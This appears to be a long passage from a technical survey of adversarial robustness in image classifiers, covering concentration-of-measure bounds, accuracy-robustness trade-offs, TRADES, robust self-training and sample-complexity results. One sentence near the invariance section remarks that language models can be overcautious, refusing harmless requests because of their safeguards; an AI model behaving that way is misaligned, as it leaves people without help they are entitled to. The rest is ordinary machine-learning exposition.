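The result extends to any input made of independent parts, even if each part has a different distribution. If an attacker may replace parts outright, the distance is the number of parts replaced. For 3,072 independent parts and a 1% error rate, the bound that the paper takes from the mathematician Michel Talagrand implies that replacing at most 128 parts, or about 4%, is enough to cause an error on half of all inputs. Independence is a very strong assumption for images, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

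The theorems prove only that nearby errors exist, and an attacker still has to find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an efficient algorithm can find them when the inputs are made of independent parts and the error rate is not vanishingly small. In those cases, a defender can't rely on the search being too hard.

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, covers a wider family, including normal distributions with unequal variances and uniform distributions on many curved surfaces. His condition is a transportation-cost inequality, which limits how far one has to move probability to turn the distribution μ into another distribution ν:

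$$W_2(\nu,\mu) \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)}.$$

Here *W*₂ is the smallest root-mean-square distance the data must move to turn one distribution into the other, KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and σ is the natural noise level of the class. Let ν be the same data restricted to the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The KL term is then log(1/error rate), so an attacker could move all the data onto errors at an average distance of at most σ√(2 log(1/error rate)). For a 1% error rate, this is about 3σ.

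Dohmatob also attacked a network that was 98% accurate on MNIST. As he allowed larger changes to the images, its accuracy fell slowly at first and then collapsed, as the theory predicts. This is only weak evidence that handwritten digits satisfy his condition, because accuracy would collapse in the same way for any network where most images are about equally far from the nearest error.

### Bounds that do not need an error rate

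Two of the 2018 papers assume that no class takes up more than half of the space, instead of assuming that the classifier makes errors. For any given class, the other classes together then cover at least half of the space, so by concentration of measure nearly every point is close to them. Almost every input is therefore close to a point that the classifier labels differently.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove this for images whose *n* pixel values range from 0 to 1, so that each image is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube. Let *U* be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has *U* = 1. A random image from the class is either misclassified or within an l2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

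$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

With *U* = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is above 99.9%, although opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart when *n* is 3,072.

Fawzi and colleagues instead assume that a generative model *g* produces the images, turning a list of *d* independent normal numbers into a picture. They require *g* to be smooth. In the simplest version, changing the list by some distance changes the picture by at most *L* times as much. If no class has more than half of the probability, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

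$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

At η = 2*L* this is 83%. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of about √*d*, so the change is relatively small when the generator is smooth and *d* is large. By the same reasoning, two accurate classifiers must share many of their adversarial perturbations. This could explain why attacks transfer between networks, without assuming that they have learned the same fragile features.

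Fawzi and colleagues show that restricting the attacker to natural images does little to avoid these limits, even though attacked images usually look unlike anything a camera would produce. Their bound already holds for an attacker who may use only images that *g* can generate. A defender can also protect a classifier against unnatural images by first replacing each input with the nearest image that *g* can generate. If the attacker moves an image by a distance *r*, the replacement is at most *r* from the attacked image and so at most 2*r* from the original. A classifier that resists natural changes of size 2*r* then resists all changes smaller than *r*.

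### When the correct label changes too

Shafahi, Fawzi and their colleagues count an image as vulnerable if a small change to it makes the classifier give it a different label, whether or not the new label is right. Even a classifier that is never wrong can have vulnerable images under this definition. If someone redraws a handwritten 3 in tiny steps until it becomes an 8, a perfect classifier has to change its label at some step, and the images just before and after that step differ only slightly.

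Mahloujifar and colleagues count a changed input as an error only if the classifier's label differs from the correct label for that changed input. A perfect classifier is perfectly robust under this definition, so their theorem assumes a nonzero error rate. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) draws the same distinction in its review of the inevitability results, and notes that many of them count any change in the classifier's output as an error.

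*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) emphasizes that another kind of bound applies even to classifiers with no errors on unaltered inputs. This bound is easiest to see where classes are close together. If an attacker can turn a 3 and an 8 into the same ambiguous image, no classifier can give that image both original labels. This limits robust accuracy as benchmarks measure it, but much of the limit arises because benchmarks count only the original label as correct, even after the content has changed.

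The definitions agree if no allowed change alters the correct label. This is roughly true of CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, apart from the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found. At larger limits, the choice of definition matters more, and theorems that count every change of label are weaker evidence of a security problem.

### Whether real images concentrate

Suppose every pixel value in CIFAR-10 images varied independently, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range. For a classifier with a 1% error rate, half of all images would lie within an l2 distance of 0.58 of an error, and more than 99.99% would lie within 1.74, the length of the largest change that the 8/255 limit allows. No classifier with a measurable error rate could be robust at that distance.

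Real photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that variation is even. The photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class have a participation ratio of about 10, so at least one direction must carry a tenth or more of the total variance. A normal distribution would then have a standard deviation of at least 4.4 in that direction, compared with 0.25 if variation were even. A classifier's errors could all lie at the far end of that direction, in which case at most 3% of images would be within 1.74 of an error. These figures are only illustrative, because photographs do not follow a normal distribution.

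Gilmer and colleagues found the same thing in real data. They looked for a set that contained 1% of MNIST images and was as far as possible from the rest, using a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most. The average l2 distance from an image to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, with a 1.4% error rate, had an estimated average distance of 5.0, though a better attack might find closer errors. Concentration therefore can't explain why the ordinary network was so fragile, since the errors of a classifier with about the same error rate could in principle be five times farther away on average.

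A single well-chosen set shows only that robust error sets exist. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a general method for estimating the limit from data in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They search for the set that contains a given share of the images and grows least when expanded to include every point within the attacker's maximum change. The search must use simple shapes, because otherwise it could draw tiny regions around a few individual images in the sample, and we would learn nothing about new images.

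For l-infinity attacks, Mahloujifar and colleagues cover most of the data with high-dimensional boxes and treat everything outside as error. An image is safe if it lies deeper inside a box than the attacker can move it. They prove that with enough data and boxes, their estimate of the limit on robustness converges to the true limit. On most of the image benchmarks and attack sizes they tried, the best robust networks of the time fell far short of the estimated limit. They conclude that concentration is not the only cause of vulnerability. The later rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 supports this conclusion, because it could not have happened if the earlier networks were already at a geometric limit.

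The method does not show that anyone can train a classifier whose errors lie outside the boxes. That region might be unrelated to which images are hard to classify, and training does not give free control over where a classifier makes mistakes. The estimates give the most robustness that geometry alone permits, and the achievable robustness could be much lower.

Shafahi and colleagues' theorem is just as sensitive to how images are distributed. If the images of a class used only 99% of the range of each of their 3,072 pixel values, they would fit into a fraction 0.99³⁰⁷² of the cube's volume, and *U* would be at least 2.6 × 10¹³. At a distance of 1.74, the theorem gives no guarantee once *U* exceeds about 2 × 10⁹. Such a class might still be vulnerable, but the theorem could not prove it. Real photographs fill far less of the cube than this, and if they lie on a surface with fewer dimensions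 than the cube, *U* is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the images, which makes *U* finite but leaves it enormous if the noise is small.

Their experiments also separate the effect of concentration from that of dimension itself. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, and proved that, for the best possible classifier, the l2 distance to the nearest error grows in exact proportion to the image's width, so enlarging the images makes the task no harder. As predicted, each doubling of the width doubled the size of change that an adversarially trained network could withstand. Ordinary networks became more fragile as the images grew, which must be due to how they were trained.

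Shafahi and colleagues then compared enlarged digits, which have 3,136 pixel values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute part of this to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class more widely and lowers *U*. This is plausible, but the comparison does not separate a limit in the data from the difficulty of learning to classify photographs. They call the question of whether vulnerability is inevitable "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

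Fawzi and colleagues compared their bound with trained networks. Using a generator trained on CIFAR-10, they calculated that an attacker could change any classifier's label for a quarter of the images by altering each image by at most 10% of an image's typical length. An adversarially trained network failed at 0.2%, and ordinary networks at about 0.02%. Part of the fiftyfold gap between the bound and the adversarially trained network comes from a cautious estimate of how smooth the generator is. When they measured changes in the generator's input instead, which removes smoothness from the calculation, the bound was 1.6% and the adversarially trained network failed at 0.36%.

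*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

### Limits on the change to each pixel

The theorems are strongest for the l2 norm, whereas many benchmarks use the l-infinity norm. For example, a classifier might label images by whether the first pixel value is above one half. If images are spread uniformly over the unit cube, an attacker who may change every value by up to 8/255 can change the label of only about 6% of them, those whose first value is within 0.031 of one half. Changing the other 3,071 values doesn't help. Shafahi and colleagues found that their bound is weak for the l-infinity norm, and that for the cube this weakness comes from the geometry rather than from their proof.

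Dohmatob states a much stronger result for the l-infinity norm, in which the change to each value needed to cause an error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. This result can't hold for every classifier. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, and the classifier errs whenever the first value is more than 2.33*s* above average. Its error rate is 1%, and an attacker must be able to change that value by 2.33*s* to cause errors on half of the inputs, regardless of the number of dimensions.

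The stronger result holds for a classifier that weighs all 3,072 values equally. The attacker then needs to change each value by only 2.33*s*/55, or 0.042*s*. If *s* is a quarter of the brightness range, the change is less than 3/255 of that range. Geometry makes a classifier vulnerable to such changes only if its decisions depend on many small signals.

### The comparison with human vision

People recognize most of the images that fool networks, which suggests that vulnerability is avoidable. But a theorem by Fawzi and colleagues applies to every way of labelling images, including a person's. If a smooth generator with a very large latent dimension *d* produced natural images, tiny changes would alter what people see in most of them. So if human vision withstands such changes, no generator of this kind describes natural images. With *d* = 100, as in their experiments, the bound is loose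 enough to be compatible with human robustness.

The comparison is a weaker argument against theorems that assume a nonzero error rate. In practice, the correct label of a photograph is whatever people agree it shows, so people as a group make no errors by definition, and the bound does not limit them.

The robustness of human vision is also uncertain. Researchers can use a network's gradients to search for the most harmful change to an image, but they can't compute gradients through a person's visual system. Most of the altered images that people have seen were designed to fool a network, and people mislabel some of those too. People label the rest correctly, which shows that a classifier can withstand the particular changes that defeat current networks, but these tests don't measure how small a change could fool a person.

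## Trade-offs between accuracy and robustness

Training a classifier to be robust usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs, even where the geometry of the data permits a robust classifier. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) compares networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255. An ordinary network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.8% under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3%.

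Researchers disagree about what causes this loss of accuracy. It may be inherent in the data, in which case every robust classifier must lose some accuracy, or it may come from too few training images or poor training methods. Better training could remove the loss only in the second case.

### A task where the trade-off is certain

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability *p*, for example 95%, and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each of *d* weak features follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean η*y*, where η is small.

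Suppose η is 3/√*d* and there are 10,000 weak features. Each has a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, so a guess based on one of them is right only about 51% of the time. Their average has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the wrong sign only if it is at least three standard deviations from its mean. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right with probability Φ(3), or 99.87%, without using the strong feature.

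An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06 from each weak feature of a +1 input. This moves the means of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, so they behave exactly like those of a −1 input, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The same change moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94. Its sign stays the same, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

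The earlier example of a visible shape and a faint texture worked in a similar way, but here there is a limit that applies to every classifier. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if clean accuracy is at least 1 − *q*, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; q\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When *p* is 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature reaches.

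The limit exists because an attacked input can look exactly like a clean input of the other class. Suppose the strong feature is +1 and the weak features point to −1. This could be an attacked +1 input, 95% of which have a correct strong feature, or a clean −1 input, 5% of which have a wrong one. A classifier that always follows the strong feature here gains 95 points of robust accuracy and loses 5 points of clean accuracy. If it does so a fifth of the time, it gains 19 points and loses 1.

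Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training can fail to produce a robust classifier even with unlimited data. In their setting, one robust feature matches the label with probability *p*, and many other features are each weakly predictive. If the weak features are strong enough, a soft-margin support vector machine trained on the whole distribution has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, its clean and robust accuracy are both *p*.

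They looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. When they trained without attacks but left out the weak pixels, the classifier was also robust. Adding those pixels back raised its accuracy on unperturbed images but made it less robust.

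The theorem concerns one artificial distribution, so it cannot show that photographs behave the same way. Tsipras and colleagues nevertheless wrote in the 2019 conference version that the loss of accuracy seen in practice is an inevitable consequence of the two goals. In the online version, they wrote only that it may be, which is as much as the evidence supports.

It is also debatable whether the attacked inputs in this task are adversarial examples. For a typical attacked +1 input, the odds are millions to one that a clean input with the same features would have the label −1, so a classifier that changes its answer to −1 is giving the most likely label. Calling this an error requires some other standard for the correct label, such as the judgment of a person who sees only the strong feature.

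### Natural error and boundary error

A classifier can fail under attack because it was already wrong about the clean input, or because the attacker pushed a correctly classified input across a decision boundary. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the first natural error and the second boundary error:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

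Robust error is one minus robust accuracy. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at the start of this section, the 99.2% robust error consists of 4.8% natural error and 94.4% boundary error. Adversarial training reduced the boundary error to 41.5% but increased the natural error to 12.7%.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with points on a line, divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. The attacker can move a point by ε, which is always enough to reach a neighbouring stripe. A perfect classifier has no natural error but 100% boundary error, while one that always answers "positive" has 50% natural error and no boundary error, so its robust error is half as large. However, moving a point into the next stripe changes its true class, so this example penalizes the perfect classifier for correctly changing its prediction.

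The split is more useful as a training method, which Zhang and colleagues call TRADES. They replace each kind of error with a smooth loss and minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x),y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta\in S} L(f(x),f(x+\delta))\right].$$

The TRADES loss has two terms. The first penalizes wrong answers on clean inputs. The second, weighted by 1/λ, penalizes differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked inputs. Ordinary adversarial training instead penalizes wrong answers on attacked inputs, so it has no separate setting for the balance between accuracy and robustness. The second TRADES term needs no labels, so the model can also train on unlabelled images.

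Zhang and colleagues trained small networks with different weights on the second term:

| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the first increase in weight raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. The second raises robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST, robustness improves with almost no loss of clean accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the task being easier. The table shows the trade-off for one method and one network on each dataset, and another method could do better on both measures.

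### When no accurate predictor is smooth

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, derives a condition for the trade-off that does not depend on a special distribution. Let *R*(*f*) be the average loss of a predictor *f* on clean inputs and *R*ε(*f*) its robust risk for changes Δ of size up to ε. For two common losses, squared error and the log loss used to train most classifiers, every predictor satisfies

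$$R(f) + R_\varepsilon(f) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{6}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(X+\Delta)-f(X)\|_1^2\right].$$

The right-hand side measures how sharply the output can change under the input changes available to the attacker. If the outputs for two neighbouring inputs are far apart, they can't both be close to the same correct answer, so at least one of the losses must be large. So if the output of every nearly optimal predictor changes this sharply, a robust predictor must be less accurate, however much data is available.

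In linear regression, changing the input by a vector of length ε can shift the prediction by as much as ε times the length of the weight vector. If, for every nearly optimal weight vector, the square of that shift is much greater than the lowest achievable error, then no linear predictor can be both nearly optimal and robust.

When the loss counts errors, the result is almost obvious, because a classifier that gives two different labels to inputs within the attacker's reach must be wrong about one of them. The result is useful because it reduces the dispute to whether a smooth, nearly optimal predictor exists for the task, which Bahmani does not answer for photographs.

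*A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers weak evidence that higher accuracy comes with a sharper loss surface. Inserting rows and columns of constant pixels into CIFAR-10 images raised a network's clean accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%, but attacks then worked mainly through the inserted pixels, where the loss rose steeply. The evidence is weak because the original network had only 0.01% robust accuracy, so it had almost no robustness to lose. Resetting the inserted pixels before classification raised robust accuracy to 86.25%, but only against attacks that didn't account for the reset. An attacker who knew about it could concentrate on the original pixels.

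### Distances between classes

If classes are far enough apart, a classifier can place its boundaries too far from the images for an attacker's perturbations to cross. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) reports these distances in the l-infinity norm. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. In MNIST, the smallest distance was 0.737, against a limit of 0.1. In SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, it was 0.094, against a limit of 0.031. The SVHN figure excludes three duplicate or very noisy images.

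They then prove that if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2*r* apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to *r*. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An input starts at least 2*r* from every other class, so after a change smaller than *r*, it is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from the others. The classifier's scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/*r*, so the smooth, accurate predictor that Bahmani's argument requires exists whenever classes are separated this way.

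The proof is sound, but in it "class" means every image that could occur in the class, whereas the measurements cover only the images in a collection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that close pairs must be rare, because none appeared between the test and training images.

That reply is weak, because points sampled in a high-dimensional space are nearly always far apart, even when a trade-off exists. Tsipras and colleagues proved that their task has a trade-off, yet its inputs would easily pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, any two inputs with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, although the attacker changes each feature by only 0.06.

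Evidence also suggests that CIFAR-10 classes come much closer together than 0.212. In the labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about 280 of the attacked images looked like another class, although each was within 0.031 of the original photograph. Images that people would assign to different classes can therefore be within 0.031 of each other, even though no two photographs from different classes in the collection are that close.

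Yang and colleagues' training experiments are better evidence against an inherent trade-off. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 99.8% clean accuracy and about 93% robust accuracy on its 50,000 training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on test images. The network could be both accurate and robust on the same images, though it did much worse on new ones.

Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it generalizes better, improved both clean and robust accuracy. With TRADES on SVHN, adding dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, both rose by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. Since both measures improved, the networks trained without dropout had not reached an inherent limit on the trade-off. However, the attack used to measure robust accuracy ran for only ten steps,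 so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

### Losses from finite data

Raghunathan and colleagues explain how adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when no trade-off exists in principle. They assume that the allowed changes to an input never alter the correct answer and that the model is flexible enough to represent the true function. A predictor that is both perfectly accurate and robust then exists, and the model would learn it given enough data.

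Their simplest example is a linear model with three unknown weights, whose true values are 1, 0 and some third number. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), which determines the third weight but gives no information about the first two. Training chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to 0. If a second input, (1, 1, 0), is added with its correct answer, 1, the first two weights must sum to 1, and the smallest solution sets both to 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but makes the second, which was correct, wrong.

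The effect on new inputs depends on how much each feature varies. If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. The added answer was correct, but predictions got worse because of the rule that training used to choose among solutions that fit the data. Adversarial training can make predictions worse in the same way, because it adds many inputs near the training images without determining what the network does elsewhere.

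If this is the cause, the loss in clean accuracy should shrink with more data. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the number of labelled images grew. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports the same for an artificial task in which the true function is a staircase.

Tsipras and colleagues had observed an apparently opposite trend. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only as the training set grew. Both results can be right. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical study by Min and others in which the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to nothing if the perturbations are small. If the perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer, the gap remains even with infinite data.

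Unlabelled images can supply some of the missing data. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels a large collection of new images, and a second network is then adversarially trained on both the original and the newly labelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression without noise, this removes the loss of accuracy entirely if the unlabelled data are unlimited. On CIFAR-10, they added 500,000 unlabelled images, which raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%.

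This reduced the loss in clean accuracy from 7.9 points to 4.6. The second figure is relative to an ordinary network that used the same extra images and reached 96.4%. The loss also depends on the perturbation set. For rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, robust self-training gave 95.8% clean accuracy, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. Rotated and shifted photographs are useful extra training examples because they resemble clean data, which is much less true of images with an adversarial pattern added.

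### Whether the trade-off is inherent

The trade-off is inherent for some distributions, including the one Tsipras and colleagues use. Their result requires that *p*, the probability that the strong feature matches the label, be below 1. If the feature always matched, a classifier could use it alone and be perfectly accurate and robust. For a real task, whether the trade-off is inherent depends on whether the features that an attacker can't change are enough to determine the label.

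Accuracy and robustness are probably compatible for photographs that people label by looking at them. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that when perturbations are imperceptible, people are an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. But if the correct label is whatever people agree a picture shows, outperforming one hurried labeller does not show that fragile features are necessary for accuracy. They may only make up for a network's difficulty in extracting robust features.

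The claim is more plausible when the label is a natural outcome rather than a human judgment, such as when a classifier predicts from a scan whether a patient will later develop a disease. Faint signals in the scan may be the only ones that distinguish some patients who will develop the disease from those who won't, and ignoring them would reduce accuracy even with unlimited data.

On standard image benchmarks, the evidence suggests that robust training reduces accuracy mostly because of limited data and current training methods. A small part of the loss is unavoidable, because some perturbations allowed to the attacker change what people see. No experiment has yet shown that the rest would disappear with enough data, and theorems on sample size suggest that the amount needed could be very large.

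### The cost in published models

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy without saying how an ordinary model would have done. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated the difference for 186 models published between 2018 and 2024. They come from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every model with the same set of four attacks. The table gives average gaps in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

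| Benchmark and attack limit | Same design, exact matches only | Best ordinary model | Ten most robust models against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | −7.9 | −12.0 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | −4.0 | −7.7 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | −14.0 | −29.5 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | −8.5 | −17.9 | −13.1 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones. The first column of gaps best measures the accuracy lost to robustness itself, because the second and third also include differences in network design and training data. But it covers only 90 of the 186 models, including just nine for CIFAR-10 under l2 attacks and ten for CIFAR-100.

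Comparing a robust model with an ordinary one of exactly the same design still doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Some of the robust models had extra training data, and for ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from an older training recipe even where an improved one existed. Both probably make the accuracy gap smaller than it would be with the same data and training recipe.

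Losing a few percentage points of clean accuracy can also mean many more errors. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model had 99.5% clean accuracy. The robust model made about 13 times as many errors on ordinary images. A system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one came closest to the best ordinary model on this benchmark, with a gap of 4.3 points.

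Whether it is worth trading accuracy for robustness depends on how often attacks occur. In Raghunathan and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary network was 7.9 percentage points more accurate on clean images, and the adversarially trained one was 45 points more accurate on attacked images. If all errors do equal harm, the adversarially trained network is the better choice only when more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. Robust self-training lowers that threshold to about 7%. Few systems face attacks that often, and Yang and colleagues warn that designers may give up robustness for this reason. The threshold is lower if an error that an attacker chose does far more damage than an ordinary one.

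### Robustness to several kinds of change

Training a network to resist one type of perturbation may not make it more robust to another, and can even make it more vulnerable. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that, in a simple statistical setting, increasing robustness to one type of perturbation must reduce robustness to another.

The task of Tsipras and colleagues shows how the best defence can depend on the attacker. Suppose a second attacker is limited by the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the features. With a budget of 2, this attacker can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. Spreading the same budget over 10,000 weak features shifts their average by only 0.0002, so the averaging classifier keeps nearly all of its 99.87% accuracy. The best defence is therefore to use the weak features against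 the l1 attacker and the strong feature against the l-infinity attacker.

No classifier can withstand both the l-infinity attacker and the l1 attacker. Suppose an input's strong feature is +1 and its weak features point to −1. The l-infinity attacker can produce this input from most inputs of class +1 by shifting the weak features, and the l1 attacker can produce it from most inputs of class −1 by flipping the strong feature. The classifier has to give the same answer in both cases, so if an attacker may use either method, robust accuracy can't be much above 50%.

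Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks against l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks together. On MNIST, these networks reached only 50% robust accuracy, whereas Mądry and colleagues had exceeded 89% against l-infinity attacks alone. Part of the shortfall came from gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop pointing towards harmful changes, so the attacks used in training become too weak to improve its robustness much. The 50% figure is therefore not an upper limit on what a network could achieve. Attacks that mixed two types of change reduced accuracy further, so training against each type separately does not cover their combinations.

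### Networks that miss real changes

A classifier can also be too stable, keeping its answer when a small change to the input alters the correct label. For example, it may still answer 3 after someone redraws a 3 as an 8. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study such inputs, which they call invariance-based adversarial examples, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

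In the TRADES paper's example of a line divided into positive and negative stripes, the classifier that always answers "positive" has a lower robust error than the perfect classifier only because each point keeps its original label when the attacker moves it. If a point instead takes the label of the stripe where it ends up, the perfect classifier makes no errors. The constant classifier's error is then 100%, because the attacker can move any point into a negative stripe.

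Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in real defences. They made small changes to images that changed the class human labellers assigned, but not the output of leading adversarially trained models. They did the same to models with certificates, which are proofs that no allowed change to a given input alters the output. The proofs were valid, but the guaranteed output was wrong for these changed images. They also report that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make models less accurate on images changed in this way.

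A classifier can miss small changes that alter the correct label if it relies on features that are predictive in a dataset but too robust. Suppose every 8 in a collection of digits happened to be in heavier ink than every 3. A classifier could use stroke thickness and score well on both clean and robust accuracy, but it would miss a thin stroke that an attacker added to turn a 3 into an 8. Standard tests can't detect this error because they always treat the original label as correct.

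To get a perfect score on the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark, a classifier must give the original label to the roughly 280 attacked images that looked like another class, which slightly rewards the mistake. Such images are more common at larger attack limits, so higher robust accuracy there is weaker evidence of a better classifier. Language models can be similarly overcautious when their safeguards lead them to refuse harmless requests.

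## What robustness costs in data, model size and compute

Even when a task has a classifier that is both accurate and robust, a developer has to find it with limited data, model size and compute. Theorists have constructed tasks on which robust learning needs far more of each than ordinary learning. Measurements on CIFAR-10 give an idea of the combined requirements in practice.

### Training examples

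*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task that a program can learn from a single example but needs many examples to learn robustly. Each input is a list of *d* values. Inputs of class +1 are normally distributed around an unknown list of means, and inputs of class −1 around the same list with every sign reversed.

Suppose there are 10,000 values, every mean is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner uses the values of one class +1 example as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but the errors largely cancel in the score of a new input. Inputs of class +1 get an average score of about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so fewer than one in a thousand of these scores have the wrong sign.

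An attacker who changes every value by 0.5, a quarter of the distance between the two class means, can shift the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights average about 4 in absolute value, so the attack shifts the score by about 20,000 and lowers the typical score from 10,000 to −10,000. The noise in the weights does little harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can use every weight, including those that carry no information about the class.

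More examples reduce this noise. Averaging 25 examples lowers the noise in each weight from 5 to 1 and the average size of a weight to about 1.2. The attacker can then shift the score by only about 5,800, too little to change the sign of a typical score.

This also explains why the number of examples needed for robust learning grows with the square root of the dimension *d*. One example is enough for ordinary learning as long as the noise is below some multiple of *d*^(1/4). Robust learning requires averaging that noise down to the size of the means, which takes a number of examples proportional to the square of the noise, or √*d*. If the inputs had 16 times as many values, the noise could double and one example would still be enough for ordinary learning. At that noise level, a robust learner that had needed 25 examples would need 100.

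A better learning algorithm would still need most of this extra data. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if the class means are drawn from a normal distribution, every learning algorithm needs at least about ε²√*d*/log *d* examples to resist changes of size ε. In the proof, the attacker computes the best possible estimate of the class means from the training examples. The attacker then subtracts this estimate from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1. Given those examples, the two classes look identical, so no classifier can do better than guessing. When there are few examples, the estimate is small in every position, so the change stays within the attacker's limit.

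The number of training examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second task, every value is exactly +1 or −1, and each matches its class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and can learn robustly from one example. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and networks needed significantly fewer of them to become robust when Schmidt and colleagues added a similar rounding step. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

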